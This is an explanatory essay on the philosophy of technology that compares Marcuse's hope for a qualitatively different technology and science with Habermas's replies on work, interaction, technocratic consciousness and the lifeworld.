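Marcuse's idea that ends can become technical draws on the French philosopher Gilbert Simondon, who published a book on the nature of technical objects in 1958. In the passages Marcuse quotes, Simondon argues that people wrongly treat questions of purpose as ethical or religious because their techniques are incomplete, and so become slaves to ends they take to be absolute. For example, villagers who cannot prevent smallpox may regard their children's deaths as part of a divine plan, but once they have a vaccine, they can discuss who should get it first. For Simondon, people free themselves by learning to organise purposes consciously and judge the result, instead of submitting to whatever arrangement they find.

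Marcuse did not fully follow Simondon. In his sixth chapter, Marcuse had quoted Simondon's attack on an "autocratic" philosophy of technics, which treats the machine as a slave for making other slaves. Simondon added that ruling over a population of machines is still ruling, and that all rule accepts the pattern of subjection. Read strictly, this would count against any mastery of nature, even a well-intentioned one.

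Marcuse kept the idea of mastery of nature but distinguished repressive mastery from liberating mastery, which reduces misery, violence and cruelty. He contrasted cultivating the soil with destroying it, extracting resources with wasting them, and clearing forests with wholesale deforestation. He did not idealise nature. He pointed out that disease is natural, and that it is natural for big fish to eat little fish, "though it may not seem natural to the little fish". He also counted the ill-treatment of animals as part of the hell on earth.

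Marcuse made a similar distinction about authority over people. In a 1967 lecture quoted in Kidd's *Technology and Nature*, he called an airline pilot's authority rational, since nobody can imagine the passengers telling the pilot what to do, and distinguished it from domination based on exploitation. But the two kinds of mastery differ in what people do with their power, and people may use the same equipment for both. The same chainsaw can clear a field or, given time, help level a forest. The distinction therefore gives Marcuse different ends, and perhaps a limit on scale, but it does not yet give him a different technology.

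### Different uses, different machines, different facts

Marcuse made three proposals of increasing ambition without always saying which one he meant. The first is to put existing technology to different uses, as a city council would if it took some buses off the airport route and ran them free to the hospital. The second is to build different machines, such as buses with low floors that a passenger in a wheelchair can board without help. Neither change requires new physics. The third is that scientists in a free society would establish different facts.

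Throughout the book, Marcuse wanted technology put to different uses, and few of his critics would object to that. In the ninth chapter he also committed himself to different machines. He was less consistent about science. In the sixth chapter he wrote that scientists in a pacified world, where the struggle for existence had eased, would arrive at different concepts of nature and "establish essentially different facts". In the ninth he said only that the new ends "might" affect pure theory.

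Marcuse knew that readers would suspect him of wanting a "qualitative physics", in which natural things once again have purposes of their own. He admitted that the suspicion was justified, but denied intending such "obscurantist ideas" and referred readers in a footnote to his last two chapters. In the ninth, he proposes more measurement, with scientists applying calculation to human purposes rather than attributing purposes to nature. This supports his denial, but it fits awkwardly with his earlier complaint about employers who treat people as units of labour time. A carer's day, for example, is measured this way when it is divided into two-hour visits. Marcuse would presumably say that it matters what the measuring is for, but he would then have to drop any suggestion that measurement by itself dominates people.

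"Different facts" can simply mean additional facts. If physicists had spent forty years on soil instead of warheads, they would know many things that nobody knows now, learned by familiar methods and consistent with present textbooks. Marcuse's remark that hypotheses would keep their rational character while developing in "an essentially different experimental context" fits this reading. But he also said that the change would affect the very structure of science, which a new research agenda would not do. If he meant that physicists in a free society would answer an already settled question differently, he gave no example, and he could hardly have given one while exempting particular findings about matter and energy from his criticism.

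### Why machines cannot free people by themselves

Marcuse followed these claims with "a strong caveat" against technological fetishism, the belief that technology will free people through its own power. He had noticed it recently among Marxist critics of industrial society, who wrote about the future omnipotence of technological man and a "technological Eros". He granted that these ideas had a core of truth, but he thought this made it more urgent to denounce the rest. He argued that technics can increase people's weakness as well as their power, and he suspected that people had never had less control over their own apparatus. Handing the apparatus over to a new state with a central plan would not solve this, because technology always depends on ends that are not technological.

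Marcuse expected that the further technical reason freed itself from exploitation, the more it would "become dependent on political direction". While firms produce for profit, the market settles many questions that nobody has to discuss. In a society that no longer produced for profit, people would have to decide for themselves whether they wanted more goods or shorter working days. Marcuse said much less about how free individuals would agree on this political direction.

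Marcuse argued that technology had developed on the basis of oppression and that technical progress could not correct this. The correction "involves a political reversal". In his account, rich countries already had enormous productive power but used it to produce more goods, advertising and weapons. People worked to replace things that manufacturers had designed to wear out, and they defended the system because it kept them supplied. Productivity could therefore double in such a society without shortening anyone's working day.

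Besides a different technology, Marcuse wanted the overdeveloped countries to reduce their standard of living, and he thought a pacified world would need a smaller population. He imagined that if advertising and television stopped, people would fall into a "traumatic void" in which they might begin to think, though he called this example "unfortunately fantastic".

*Marcuse's Critique of Technology Today* reports that researchers in science and technology studies rejected Marcuse's work as technophobic. This seems a poor description of someone who wanted machines to take over most labour. A fairer complaint is that the political reversal leaves little for engineers to do now. If design can change only along with the whole society, a better tractor is at most a small part of that change.

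### The new sensibility and the artist's example

Marcuse used the artist as a model for the engineer. Both begin with an idea of the finished thing that guides their work. He wrote that the idea of a home for human beings guides the architect of a house, and the idea of "wholesale nuclear explosion" guides the construction of the apparatus for it. He borrowed from Hegel the notion of an aesthetic reduction, in which the artist removes what external circumstances impose on a thing until its form can express freedom. He thought people had already done something like this to nature in gardens and parks. But in 1964 he still agreed with Marx that labour could never become play.

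Five years later, in *An Essay on Liberation*, Marcuse (1969) went further and suggested that freedom might enter necessary work once the stupefying jobs had gone. The people who built such a society would need a "new sensibility", a change in their senses and instincts that would make cruelty, brutality and ugliness intolerable to them. This sensibility would guide which products they made and what form those products took, and technique "would then tend to become art". By art he also meant cooking and growing things, which can give a material form without violating it. On a larger scale, he wanted parks and gardens rather than highways and parking lots.

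Bonamigo Ferreira de Souza (2023), in *Counterrevolution and Revolt, fifty Years later*, reads the change in sensibility as the precondition for any real change in technology. This would explain why collective ownership was not enough for Marcuse, since a planned economy could go on making the same things for people who had learned to want them. Marcuse acknowledged that this leads to a circle, because people need new wants before they will make a revolution, but he could imagine those wants arising only in a revolution. He hoped that the student rebels and black militants had begun to break out of this circle. He also thought smaller demands, such as better zoning, less noise and city districts closed to cars, might become subversive if they accumulated.

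In the essay, Marcuse asks, with some impatience, whether he has to repeat that technology is not the cause of repression. He says that only its "use and restriction in the repressive society" make it a vehicle of domination. This is the least ambitious of his proposals, and it contradicts his statement in the Weber essay that technology itself is domination. In the next paragraph he returns to design, writing that class interest "builds the unsafe and obsolescent automobiles".

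A few pages later, Marcuse says that people would have to reconstruct science and technology, and he calls the result a *gaya scienza*, Nietzsche's phrase for a joyful science. Simpson (2017) takes the first use of the phrase to mean technology in a narrow sense, freed from a dominating rationality, which would not commit Marcuse to a new physics. Near the end of the essay, Marcuse says that the new ways of producing would be new "not only (and perhaps not at all)" in their technical innovations, because the important change was in needs and relationships. If he meant "perhaps not at all," a free society might manage with the machines it inherited, and he had given up much of his 1964 proposal.

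### Nature as a subject

In *Counterrevolution and Revolt* (1972) Marcuse extended the idea to the natural world. Kidd quotes him calling nature an ally in the struggle against exploitative societies and asking people to treat it as a subject, a "life-force in its own right". Marcuse denied that the universe has any plan and described liberation as a possible human plan "brought to bear upon nature". He also rejected any return to a pretechnological stage and conceded that his approach was "outrageously unscientific".

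Bonamigo Ferreira de Souza traces the idea partly to Immanuel Kant's theory of beauty. According to Kant, people who find natural forms beautiful judge nature as if it had purposes, without claiming to know that it has any. On this reading, treating nature as a subject is first of all a way of perceiving it. Marcuse wanted people to see nature as a "totality of life" to protect and cultivate rather than as "value-free matter." A forester who saw a wood this way would probably cut it differently from one who saw only timber, and would not need to believe that trees have minds.

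Kidd defends the call for a different technology but thinks Marcuse went wrong here. Marcuse seems to assume that whatever lies dormant in nature is good for people, but nature's potential includes that of the malaria parasite, which harms them. In 1964 he had described nature as a realm of blind suffering for people to reduce, but by 1972 he saw "gratifying forces" in it for them to release. Kidd also asks how people can appropriate nature and at the same time leave it to pursue its own ends. He cites a related complaint by the philosopher Steven Vogel, that Marcuse calls nature historical but then looks to its inherent qualities for a model of the rebuilt world. Habermas also objected that nature is not the sort of thing anyone can have a partnership with. Kidd fairly replies that Marcuse often speaks figuratively, but that leaves unclear how to apply his ideas in practice, such as when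 a forester must decide which trees to leave standing.

### Is the proposal too vague?

Marcuse refused to supply a blueprint for a new society. He wrote in 1969 that its institutions would develop by trial and error, and that an alternative people could already describe concretely would not be an alternative. This argument is reasonable for a whole society, but it is a rather weak reply to someone who asks for one example of a new machine. Marcuse did accept that the existing system "delivers the goods" and that its defenders may ask critics to justify themselves.

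Some of his admirers have looked for examples in later social movements. Vieta, in *Hope for Our Technological Inheritance*, points to enterprises in South America that workers have taken over and run themselves, and to rooftop gardeners and housing co-operatives elsewhere. These groups act on different values, but they have mostly changed who controls the land or equipment and how they share the work. Vieta describes hardly any newly designed machinery.

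Architecture is a more promising example, since clients expect a house both to stand up and to be pleasant to live in. In *Modernity Theory and Technology Studies*, Feenberg observes that traditional architecture combined historical and aesthetic expression with stability and durability, whereas strictly "utilitarian" construction is now the rule. He adds that other values, such as profit, take the place of those left out. Even a bare office block therefore reflects values. This clarifies Marcuse's remark about the architect. A cottage and a barracks rely on the same mechanics, but almost everything else about them depends on an idea of how people should live there. The example supports Marcuse's case for different machines but not his case for different facts.

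Feenberg defended Marcuse's concept of nature in 2023 but gave up the claim that a new science would establish different facts. An equation for the distance a traveller covers includes speed and time but not the beauty of the houses along the road. Feenberg concluded that physics cannot absorb the qualities it leaves out, but that engineering and medicine can respond to them. People see in daily life that children grow and fields flourish, and they can tell when something is preventing it. They can then press engineers to translate the concern into a design. After the public and doctors became worried about dirty air, regulators eventually took up the matter, and car engineers had to add catalytic converters and fuel injection to their designs and textbooks. This made clean air a technical task, much as Marcuse had said a value could become one.

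This is a good answer to the charge of vagueness, but it weakens his claim about the political reversal. The manufacturers made the change under capitalism, after spending millions of dollars lobbying against pollution controls. Feenberg accepts that such struggles have achieved more than Marcuse thought possible in the early 1960s. Marcuse could still reply that catalytic converters did not make cars smaller, longer-lasting or easier to park.

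## Habermas on technical action as common to the whole species

In "Technology and Science as 'Ideology'", published in English in *Toward a Rational Society* (1970), Habermas argued against Marcuse's new technology that people would do technical work in the same way in any society, however free. They would choose an aim, build something, measure the result and try again if it fell short. An engineer who fits a catalytic converter to make exhaust cleaner works this way, and so did the engineer who designed the dirtier car. Habermas claimed that a better machine would still extend this kind of action. He did not claim that existing machines were good or that nobody could build better ones.

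### Work and interaction

Suppose two neighbours dig a well together. Whether the shaft holds depends on the soil and the timber, and if they have misjudged either, the walls fall in. How they share the water in a dry August depends on what they have promised and what each can justify to the other. No improvement in the pump will settle that. Habermas called the digging work, or purposive-rational action, and the sharing interaction, or communicative action. He compared the two in a table, whose main entries come to this:

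| | Work | Interaction |
|---|---|---|
| What guides it | Technical rules and strategies for reaching a given end | Shared norms about what people may expect of each other |
| What makes the guidance valid | True observation or correct calculation | Mutual understanding and obligations that people recognise |
| What counts as failure | The attempt does not work | Someone breaks a norm, and others object or punish |
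| How people learn it | By acquiring skills | By growing into roles and adopting their norms |
| What progress would be | More technical control | Communication with less domination in it |

Habermas uses "work" as a technical term. In the definitions quoted by Moyer (1992) in *Habermas vs. Marcuse*, it covers instrumental action, which follows rules based on experience, such as how deep to set a post. It also covers rational choice, which means calculating which of several options is best, so a general deciding where to attack is working in this sense. A nurse washing a patient is doing more than work, because she follows the rules of hygiene but also owes the patient some courtesy.

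Moyer reports the philosopher Thomas McCarthy's objection that the contrast seems to imply that purposive-rational action is not social, although people choose and pursue their ends in a society. Habermas answered that he was separating, for analysis, two kinds of action that usually occur together, and asking which predominates. An example that contains both, like the nurse's, therefore does not refute him. But his answer also means he cannot assume that a real factory or machine belongs wholly to work.

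In the last row of the table, Habermas corrects Weber. He thought norms, and not only techniques, could become more rational if the people who live under them could discuss them without threats or deception. This let him leave technical reason much as Weber had described it and look for freedom elsewhere.

### From the hand to the brain

Habermas took his account of machines from Arnold Gehlen (1904–1976), a conservative German philosopher who held that humans are poorly equipped by nature and survive by compensating for it. The idea that tools extend the body was older. Ernst Kapp argued in 1877 that people unconsciously transfer the form and proportions of their bodies to the things they make (Brey 2000). Gehlen compared tools to organs by what they do, which is easier to defend, since a washing machine does not look like any part of a person. Oraldi (2023), in *Technology and Society in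 Habermas' Early Social Theory*, gives three examples: spectacles improve sight, a hammer adds strength, and a washing machine replaces washing by hand.

Habermas built his argument against Marcuse on this account:

1. In purposive-rational action, people choose means to an end and let success or failure correct the next attempt.
2. At first they do all of this with the body. Hands and legs move things, muscles supply the energy, eyes, ears and skin report the result, and the brain directs the whole.
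3. Tools and machines take over these functions one after another: the limbs, then the supply of energy, then the senses and finally the brain.
4. The development of technology therefore follows the structure of purposive-rational action, whatever society it happens in.
5. Human beings can stay alive only by working, with such aids, and this will remain so as long as they are built as they are.
6. If technology is a "project" at all, it is therefore a project of "the human species as a whole", and no later epoch can leave it behind.

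Habermas took the word "project" from Marcuse but changed whose undertaking it was.

The list ends with the brain, so the argument already covers thinking machines. A program that plans delivery routes takes over the choice of means, much as a crane takes over lifting. However capable it became, it would complete the series rather than start a new kind of technology. Gehlen concluded that technology could go no further than complete automation, because people would have no functions left to hand over. But the brain is on the list only as the organ that directs purposive-rational action, so the argument doesn't imply that a machine could take over the neighbours' agreement about the water.

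The order of the series is rough at best. People used the abacus long before they had steam engines, and the telescope is about a century older than the first practical steam engine. These exceptions don't undermine Habermas's argument. He presented the sequence as a way of interpreting the history of technology, and his argument requires only that each device take over some part of the cycle of aiming, acting, checking and correcting.

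Habermas, a critic of capitalism, relies on Gehlen but also criticizes him. When he allowed an English translation of a related lecture, he stipulated that its criticism of technology as ideology be read as a reply to apologists for technical progress, including Gehlen. The two positions are consistent, because an account of why people need machines does not determine who should run them.

### From technology to our technology

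Habermas concluded that as long as human beings are built as they are, nobody can see how they could give up technology, and our technology in particular, for a qualitatively different one. Including "our technology" makes this a much stronger claim. Bodily needs explain why people require some tools, but not why they have the tools of 1968. Gehlen's series, from the stone axe to the computer, fits societies with very different equipment, so it cannot show that one society's equipment is the only possible kind.

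In the same passage, Habermas describes language, as well as work, as a project of the whole species. Every society needs a language, but that doesn't mean people must keep speaking any particular one. Habermas could reply that speakers of every language make claims, question them and give reasons, and that his point about work is equally general, since people everywhere try something, check the result and correct it. This is a good reply, and it establishes neutrality in form. But different machines would then be like a different language, and the more modest part of Marcuse's proposal requires no more than that.

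Marcuse also wanted a different technical rationality, and that proposal is harder to judge. Traditional navigators in the Caroline Islands of the Pacific kept track of a voyage by imagining that the canoe stood still while a distant island slid backwards under the stars. European officers plotted a moving ship on a fixed chart. Both discovered mistakes in the same way, when the land they expected did not appear. Yet they reasoned with different concepts, and a pupil had to learn each method separately.

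A permanent need for technique therefore entails one permanent technical rationality only in the sense of trial and correction. It does not entail a single set of concepts, instruments and measures. Habermas had good grounds for the weaker claim but sometimes wrote as if he had established the stronger one. The example of the navigators does not prove Marcuse right either, because neither method is obviously freer than the other and an astronomer can explain why both work.

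### Science and the interest in control

In *Knowledge and Human Interests*, published the same year as the essay, Habermas (1968) extended the argument from machines to science. He distinguished three interests that guide inquiry. The technical interest is in predicting and controlling events. The practical interest is in understanding other people, as a historian does when reading old letters. The emancipatory interest is in becoming free of constraints that people have mistaken for facts of nature.

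Natural science yields technically usable knowledge whatever scientists want, so an "interest" in this sense is not a motive. A chemist may care only about the truth, but when she runs an experiment, she brings about certain conditions and observes what follows. The statements she can test therefore have the form "if you do this, that will happen", which a manufacturer can use as an instruction. Habermas found this connection between science and technical use in Marx, who had called industry "the real historical relation of nature, and thus of natural science, to man". He complained, however, that Marx never explicitly discussed how a science that criticises ideology differs from natural science.

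An astronomer might object that she cannot control a supernova, but Habermas claims only that scientists study nature from the viewpoint of *possible* technical control. Her predictions have the same conditional form as a chemist's, even if nobody can ever act on them. This answer is reasonable, but it makes the technical interest about as hard to check as Marcuse's "instrumentalist horizon".

Habermas also agreed with Marcuse that modern science is oriented towards control, which Marcuse called its technological a priori. But Marcuse traced this orientation to a kind of society, and hoped that science might lose it in another kind, whereas Habermas traced it to the way the species keeps itself alive. He wrote that for this function of science "there is no more 'humane' substitute" (quoted in Agger, 1976, *Marcuse & Habermas on New Science*). In the same passage, he says that a new science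 is incoherent "if indeed science is to retain the meaning of modern science", which for him includes the orientation to control. Someone who wanted a different sort of inquiry could accept this and not call that inquiry modern science. Habermas's definition would show only that the inquiry would not do what modern science does, not that it was impossible.

Before Habermas made his argument, Marcuse had discussed a similar one in *One-Dimensional Man*, by Jean Piaget, the Swiss psychologist who studied how children come to reason. Piaget held that people abstract mathematics from their own actions, such as gathering, ordering and moving things, rather than from looking at objects. These actions are more general than one like pushing, because they coordinate all the particular things a person does. Physics takes a mathematical form because people learn about objects through particular actions,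 which yield knowledge only when people coordinate them. Piaget traced this coordination to inherited reflexes and instincts.

Marcuse welcomed Piaget's recognition that even the most theoretical reasoning has a practical character. But Piaget had derived that character from biology, and so placed the foundation of science outside history, or, as Marcuse put it, beneath it. Marcuse also suspected that the argument was circular, because Piaget had assumed the physics he found in human action. Marcuse granted that scientific knowledge requires people to coordinate their actions, but he could not see why the coordination should be mathematical "by its very nature" unless the actions were already the operations of modern physics.

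Both complaints bear on Habermas, who, like Piaget, starts from a general structure of action and concludes that science could not be fundamentally different. His best answer to the first is that he does not rely on instinct. People keep themselves alive by social labour, using learned skills, so the technical interest has a place in history even though it lasts as long as the species does. The charge of circularity is more serious. Habermas can avoid it by pointing out that a potter who changes her clay because the last batch cracked is aiming, checking and correcting, and that one can see this without knowing any physics. But this description also fits a Bronze Age potter, who had no mathematical laws. To explain why such action leads to Galileo's science, Habermas would need a further argument that accurate control eventually requires measurement and mathematics. That argument may well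 succeed, since exact prediction does seem to need numbers, but it would rest on what nature is like and what has worked, not on the structure of the human body.

### Nature as a partner

Habermas's other argument was a dilemma about how people in a free society would use Marcuse's new technology. If they aim at some result in nature and adjust their methods according to what works, they are still exercising technical control, even if their aims are kinder. If they treat nature as a partner, they have moved from work to interaction, which does not accomplish practical tasks such as pumping water or setting a bone.

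Habermas did not mock the idea of a partnership with nature. In the German text that Iijima quotes, he says that people can attribute subjectivity to animals, plants and even stones, and can communicate with nature instead of merely processing it. He called this an incomplete intersubjectivity, a relation between subjects that is only partly there. He also found a peculiar charm in the thought that nature might be set free only after people had learned to talk to each other without domination. Humanity might then recognise nature as another subject and see itself as that subject's other. Habermas connected Marcuse's hope with the "resurrection of fallen nature", a promise found in Jewish and Protestant mysticism.

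But Habermas argued that even an awakened nature could not take over what technology does. A shepherd who talks to his dog all day and knows every sheep by its face still needs shears and a treatment for foot rot. This argument seems right, and it is enough to refute any proposal to do without technical control.

The passage that Iijima quotes does not support Moyer's reading, which is that Habermas thinks interaction with nature is impossible because nature is not an acting subject. Habermas takes a firmer line in *Knowledge and Human Interests*. In a passage Agger quotes, he says that nature does not conform to our categories as another person can, on the basis of mutual recognition. The two texts are compatible if partnership comes in degrees. *Habermas on Nature* (2016) draws a similar distinction. It finds indications throughout his work that people can communicate with other living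 things, though not on equal terms, and it proposes that animals can communicate but cannot engage in discourse. For example, a horse can show that it is afraid of a bridge but cannot dispute a reason for crossing it.

Feenberg (1996), in *Marcuse or Habermas*, objects that the dilemma misdescribes Marcuse. Habermas, not Marcuse, introduced the phrase "fraternal relation to nature". Marcuse did want people to relate to nature as to another subject, but Feenberg thinks he meant something closer to Aristotle's idea of a thing with tendencies of its own than to a person. Feenberg writes that Marcuse "does not recommend chatting with nature". Marcuse wanted people to recognise what natural things can become and to build that recognition into technical reasoning itself. A joiner does something like this when she studies the grain before cutting a board. She controls the wood while respecting a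 property that she did not put there.

On this reading, Marcuse can accept that the new technology is still technical control, though the joiner works differently from someone who grinds the tree into chips. As Feenberg acknowledges, Habermas could agree that engineers might design machines out of respect for ecological limits, but he would add that the essence of technology had not changed. Marcuse would say that it had. If both men would approve the same sawmill, their disagreement over essence seems to be mostly about what to call it, unless Marcuse also holds that people in a free society would reason about wood in a way that modern science does not allow, and he gave no example of such reasoning.

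Feenberg's defence works better for Marcuse's writings before 1968 than for those after. Vogel, a philosopher whose criticism of Marcuse's concept of nature Kidd cites, reads the proposal much as Habermas did. In his summary, nature becomes something with which "we could interact as a partner", and the revolution is for nature's sake as well as ours. Vogel is quoting *Counterrevolution and Revolt*, which Marcuse published four years after Habermas's essay. That book makes Habermas's criticism fairer, but the criticism was a little unfair when he made it, because it relied on a few earlier passages that he knew did not represent the whole of Marcuse's position. He observed that elsewhere in *One-Dimensional Man* the revolution changes only the institutions around technology and the values that direct it, and the technology itself is not at fault.

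### The table of 1981

Habermas returned to the question in *The Theory of Communicative Action* (1981), the large work in which he set out his mature theory of reason and society. By then he no longer relied on Gehlen's sequence. He asked which relations to the world allow people to learn cumulatively, so that each generation can build on the results of the last. Feenberg explains the answer with the help of a table from the book. Habermas distinguished three "worlds", consisting of things, other people and one's own feelings, and three attitudes that a person can take to any of them. This gives nine combinations, and he put a cross through three:

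| Attitude | Things | Other people | One's own feelings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treating them as objects | Science and technology | Markets and administration | Crossed out |
| Judging by moral obligation | Crossed out | Moral and legal reason | Moral and legal reason |
| Responding expressively | Aesthetic reason | Crossed out | Aesthetic reason |

People do enter into the crossed-out combinations, but Habermas argued that these do not lead to a growing body of results. A surgeon today knows things about infection that no surgeon knew in 1800, and she can teach them to a student. On this view, a person who feels a duty towards a river has no comparable body of knowledge to draw on, because there is no settled way to find out that an earlier idea of the duty was mistaken. Feenberg notes that Marcuse's relation to nature is one of the crossed-out combinations, and that the counterculture of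 the 1960s belongs to another, as an expressive attitude to society. Habermas thought that capitalist societies had fully developed the controlling attitude and held back moral reason. He wanted to remove the obstacles to moral reason, and he saw nothing to gain from the relations he had crossed out.

The history of laws about animals looks like evidence against Habermas. The British Parliament prohibited the cruel treatment of cattle in 1822, and in 1835 extended protection to dogs and banned bear-baiting. Later generations went further, and generally saw the earlier laws as a start they could improve on. This seems to be cumulative moral learning about something other than people.

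Habermas could reply that the learning took place among people. Members of Parliament argued with one another about the treatment of bears, and the bears took no part, so the debate belongs to the moral relation between persons. This reply leaves the table intact, but it makes the cross much less important than it looks. If people can learn how they ought to treat bears by arguing with each other, they can presumably learn how they ought to treat rivers and forests, and can require engineers to act on what they have learned. Marcuse would then get most of what he wanted from a conversation with nature, even though he would have to give up the conversation itself.

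Nelson (2011), in *Revisiting the Dialectic of Environment*, argues more broadly that by separating labour from interaction Habermas repeats the old metaphysical division between nature and spirit, reduces the natural to the instrumental, and so reinforces the destruction of animals and environments. This reading is not quite right, because Habermas distinguished ways of acting rather than kinds of thing. A slave-owner takes a controlling attitude to people, for example, and a shepherd takes a communicative one to his dog. Nelson's case is stronger against the table, in which the only knowledge of nature that accumulates, apart from the achievements of art, is knowledge of how to control it. On that view, people who want to leave a marsh alone appear to have only a feeling to set against the two centuries of hydraulics that others can cite for draining it.

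### Labour and the places people build

Agger defended Marcuse from a Marxist position. He thought Habermas had misread Marcuse as saying that machines would "vanish into thin air". According to Agger, Marcuse would give up techniques that depend on dominating nature but keep technique itself, "the very manipulation of nature". Agger admits that people cannot literally talk with trees or cats, but he holds that by thinking of them as having some worth of their own, people learn to treat one another more gently.

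This reply to the dilemma concedes Habermas's point, because if people go on manipulating nature, the new technology is still technical control. Agger was mainly interested in labour. Marx had hoped that work could become a form of self-expression, and Agger held that Marcuse kept this hope while Habermas gave it up by treating work as merely the choice of means. For Agger, the new science largely meant ending the division between experts and everyone else. He wanted people who had never had any say in science or politics to find that they too could think about nature freely and for its own sake. He accused Habermas of being satisfied with rational discussion among experts, and of wanting to reform politics and ideas while leaving production as it was.

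Some of this criticism does not apply to Habermas. He wanted public discussion, not discussion among specialists, and much of the same essay is about his worry that technical reasoning replaces such discussion. His distinction also does not protect the existing organisation of work. The rules that a factory belongs to its shareholders and that only people with a certain degree may direct a laboratory are both norms. They belong to interaction, and people can change them by agreement. If they did, a chemist's assistant might have as much say as the chemist in what to study, but both would still have to accept the result of the experiment.

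Agger is right, though, that defining work as only the choice of effective means to a given end leaves something out. A man might tighten the same bolt for thirty years. The bolt holds, so his work succeeds by the technical standard. His employer pays him the agreed wage and treats him politely, so perhaps nobody has broken a norm. But the task has harmed him, and neither column of Habermas's comparison has an obvious place for that harm. The best answer open to Habermas is that people can make interesting work one of their ends. They can agree, by argument, that nobody should have to do such a job, and engineers can then look for a way to build the machine without it. This is a good answer, but it is very close to what Marcuse meant when he said that values could become technical tasks.

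The built environment raises a different problem, one that Vogel has made central to his thinking about nature. Most people spend their lives among streets, houses, drains and parking lots that other people made. These surroundings are neither raw nature to be controlled nor partners in conversation. A town's pavement is a slab of concrete that will crack if the builders mixed it badly. It is also a rule about where people may walk and drive, which most people obey without reading any sign. The builders who laid it were working and, whether they thought about it or not, also setting a norm for everyone who would use the street.

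Habermas would say again that he was separating two aspects of one activity. Whether the concrete will bear the load is a question for the engineers, and whether the town should give more room to cars is one for the residents. This division works for many decisions. A council can vote for a bridge and leave the stress calculations to engineers. The division works less well for the height of a kerb. A high kerb keeps cars off the pavement and wheelchairs off the road. The engineer who picks the height settles both matters, so the two aspects, though distinct in thought, cannot be decided separately.

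Oraldi tries to keep Habermas's main claim while allowing for cases like this. He thinks Habermas was wrong to treat technology as nothing but technical rationality, and proposes to distinguish "technique" from "technology". People in every period have had a general interest in changing their surroundings to suit themselves. Their devices need not be neutral, however, because the same device can also reflect a particular group's interest, such as a firm's interest in profit. Oraldi notes that Feenberg, who criticises Habermas for looking outside history, himself speaks of a "basic technical relation" that holds in all periods. On this view, the difficulty does not come from Habermas's claim about the species, which explains why there will always be kerbs, or something that does their job, but does not determine their height.

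## Habermas on technical reasoning that replaces public decision

Habermas thought that technology would keep its basic form in any society, but he considered its role in modern politics harmful. Much of "Technology and Science as 'Ideology'" is about governments that treat running society as a technical problem, and citizens who come to believe that they have nothing to decide. Habermas credited Marcuse with noticing this but disagreed with him about the remedy.

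### How political questions became technical

Habermas (1968) summarized the argument in *Some Conditions for Revolutionizing Late Capitalist Societies*, a lecture at a summer school on the Yugoslav island of Korčula. In the nineteenth century, defenders of capitalism could say that the market was fair by itself, because each party to a bargain gave and received equal value. This defence lost its force from the last quarter of the century, as governments intervened more and more to prevent economic crises. Once officials openly corrected the market, people could hold them responsible for the results. Officials could not return to justifying their rule by tradition, so they promised growth, secure jobs, a steady income and a chance for able children to rise through school.

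Habermas thought this promise changed what politics was about. He distinguished technical questions, about the best means to a given end, from practical ones, about which norms people should accept and how they want to live together. The question of how far a central bank must raise interest rates to bring inflation down to 2 per cent is technical, while the question of whether it is right to put 50,000 people out of work to do so is practical. A government that takes stable growth as its settled aim tends to discuss only technical questions. Habermas said its work becomes "negative" because its officials mainly try to prevent breakdowns.

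Experts can solve technical problems without a public debate, and a debate might get in their way, since people could start asking why growth or the private ownership of industry should be taken for granted. The arrangement therefore works best if most people stay out of politics, apart from occasionally choosing between rival teams of leaders. But citizens of a democracy need some reason to accept this.

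Habermas attributed this to the new role of science. Large firms had combined research, technology and sales in one system, and states paid for further research, mostly military, whose results were also used in civilian goods. He concluded that science and technology had become the leading productive force, and that the labour of shop-floor workers, which Marx had treated as the only source of surplus value, mattered less and less. Economic growth now depended on technical progress, and nearly everything governments promised depended on growth. It could therefore look as if technical progress determined what governments had to do, so that someone who objected to a new motorway would seem to be objecting to progress itself.

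### Why "ideology" is in quotation marks

An ideology, in the Marxist sense, is a set of beliefs that makes a form of rule look justified by hiding something about it. Habermas called the belief that technical progress determines politics "technocratic consciousness", and he considered it false. He described it as "less ideological" than older ideologies because it contains no picture of a good life. The older doctrine of fair exchange, for example, included a picture of free people dealing justly with each other, and workers could complain that their employers did not live up to it. Critics of technocratic consciousness have no such promise to hold its defenders to, so Habermas thought it was harder to resist. He also thought it did wider damage, because it harms the interest that all human beings have in deciding together how to live.

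The quotation marks in the title suit this mixed judgement and the double role Habermas gave science and technology, as both productive forces and ideology. A vaccine protects people whatever they believe about it, so nobody can dismiss the science behind it as they might dismiss the divine right of kings. The ideology lies in treating such successes as proof that experts can also settle questions about how people should live.

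Habermas argued more convincingly that such a system would benefit from an uninterested public than that the public had adopted a technocratic outlook. He cited no survey of what most people believed, and they might have stayed out of politics because they were content or doubted that their votes would change anything. His evidence came from early American studies of student activists, who were exceptions to this lack of interest. The studies found that the activists mostly came from well-off families, often had above-average marks and cared less about careers than other students. Habermas inferred that more income and leisure would not win them over, because they were protesting against being offered such compensations in place of a say. This fits his theory, but he acknowledged that there was little data, and the students were an unusual group.

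### Two kinds of rationalisation

Habermas replied to Weber that "rationalisation" refers to two processes, either of which can happen without the other. People can find more effective means to their ends, and they can also make their norms more reasonable. The second is possible only "through removing restrictions on communication", he wrote in the essay, as quoted in the Los Angeles Review of Books. A hospital becomes more rational in the first way if it halves its waiting list by scheduling operations better, and in the second if nurses can challenge the rota without fear for their jobs.

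In the same passage Habermas says that growing technical power can help to free people, but only if it does not replace the other kind of rationality, as he feared it would. Oraldi describes the result as a change from *homo faber*, the human as maker, to *homo fabricatus*, the human as something made, in a society that works like one large machine with people among its parts.

Habermas's remedy was to limit technical reasoning to technical questions and return the rest to public discussion. He thought this also captured what was right in Marcuse's phrase about the political content of technical reason. In the German text that Iijima quotes, Habermas says the real trouble is that a rationality suited to science and technology has spread to a whole way of life. He therefore objected to how far people extend technical reason, while Marcuse had found fault with technical reason itself.

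But someone has to decide which questions are technical. A parliament that hands interest rates to a central bank has made a political choice, and it may present that choice as purely technical. Habermas could reply that the public should decide which questions are technical, and should be free to change its decision later. On that view, experts can advise on the decision but have no special authority over it.

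### Money and power in everyday life

In *The Theory of Communicative Action* Habermas turned this contrast into a theory of modern society. He borrowed Husserl's word "lifeworld" for the shared background of language, assumptions and habits that lets people understand each other. Against this background they pass on a culture, form lasting ties and bring up children, largely by talking. The "system" consists of the market economy and the state administration, which coordinate people without requiring them to agree. A customer can buy a loaf without convincing the baker that she deserves it. Habermas called money and power "steering media" because they replace discussion in guiding what people do.

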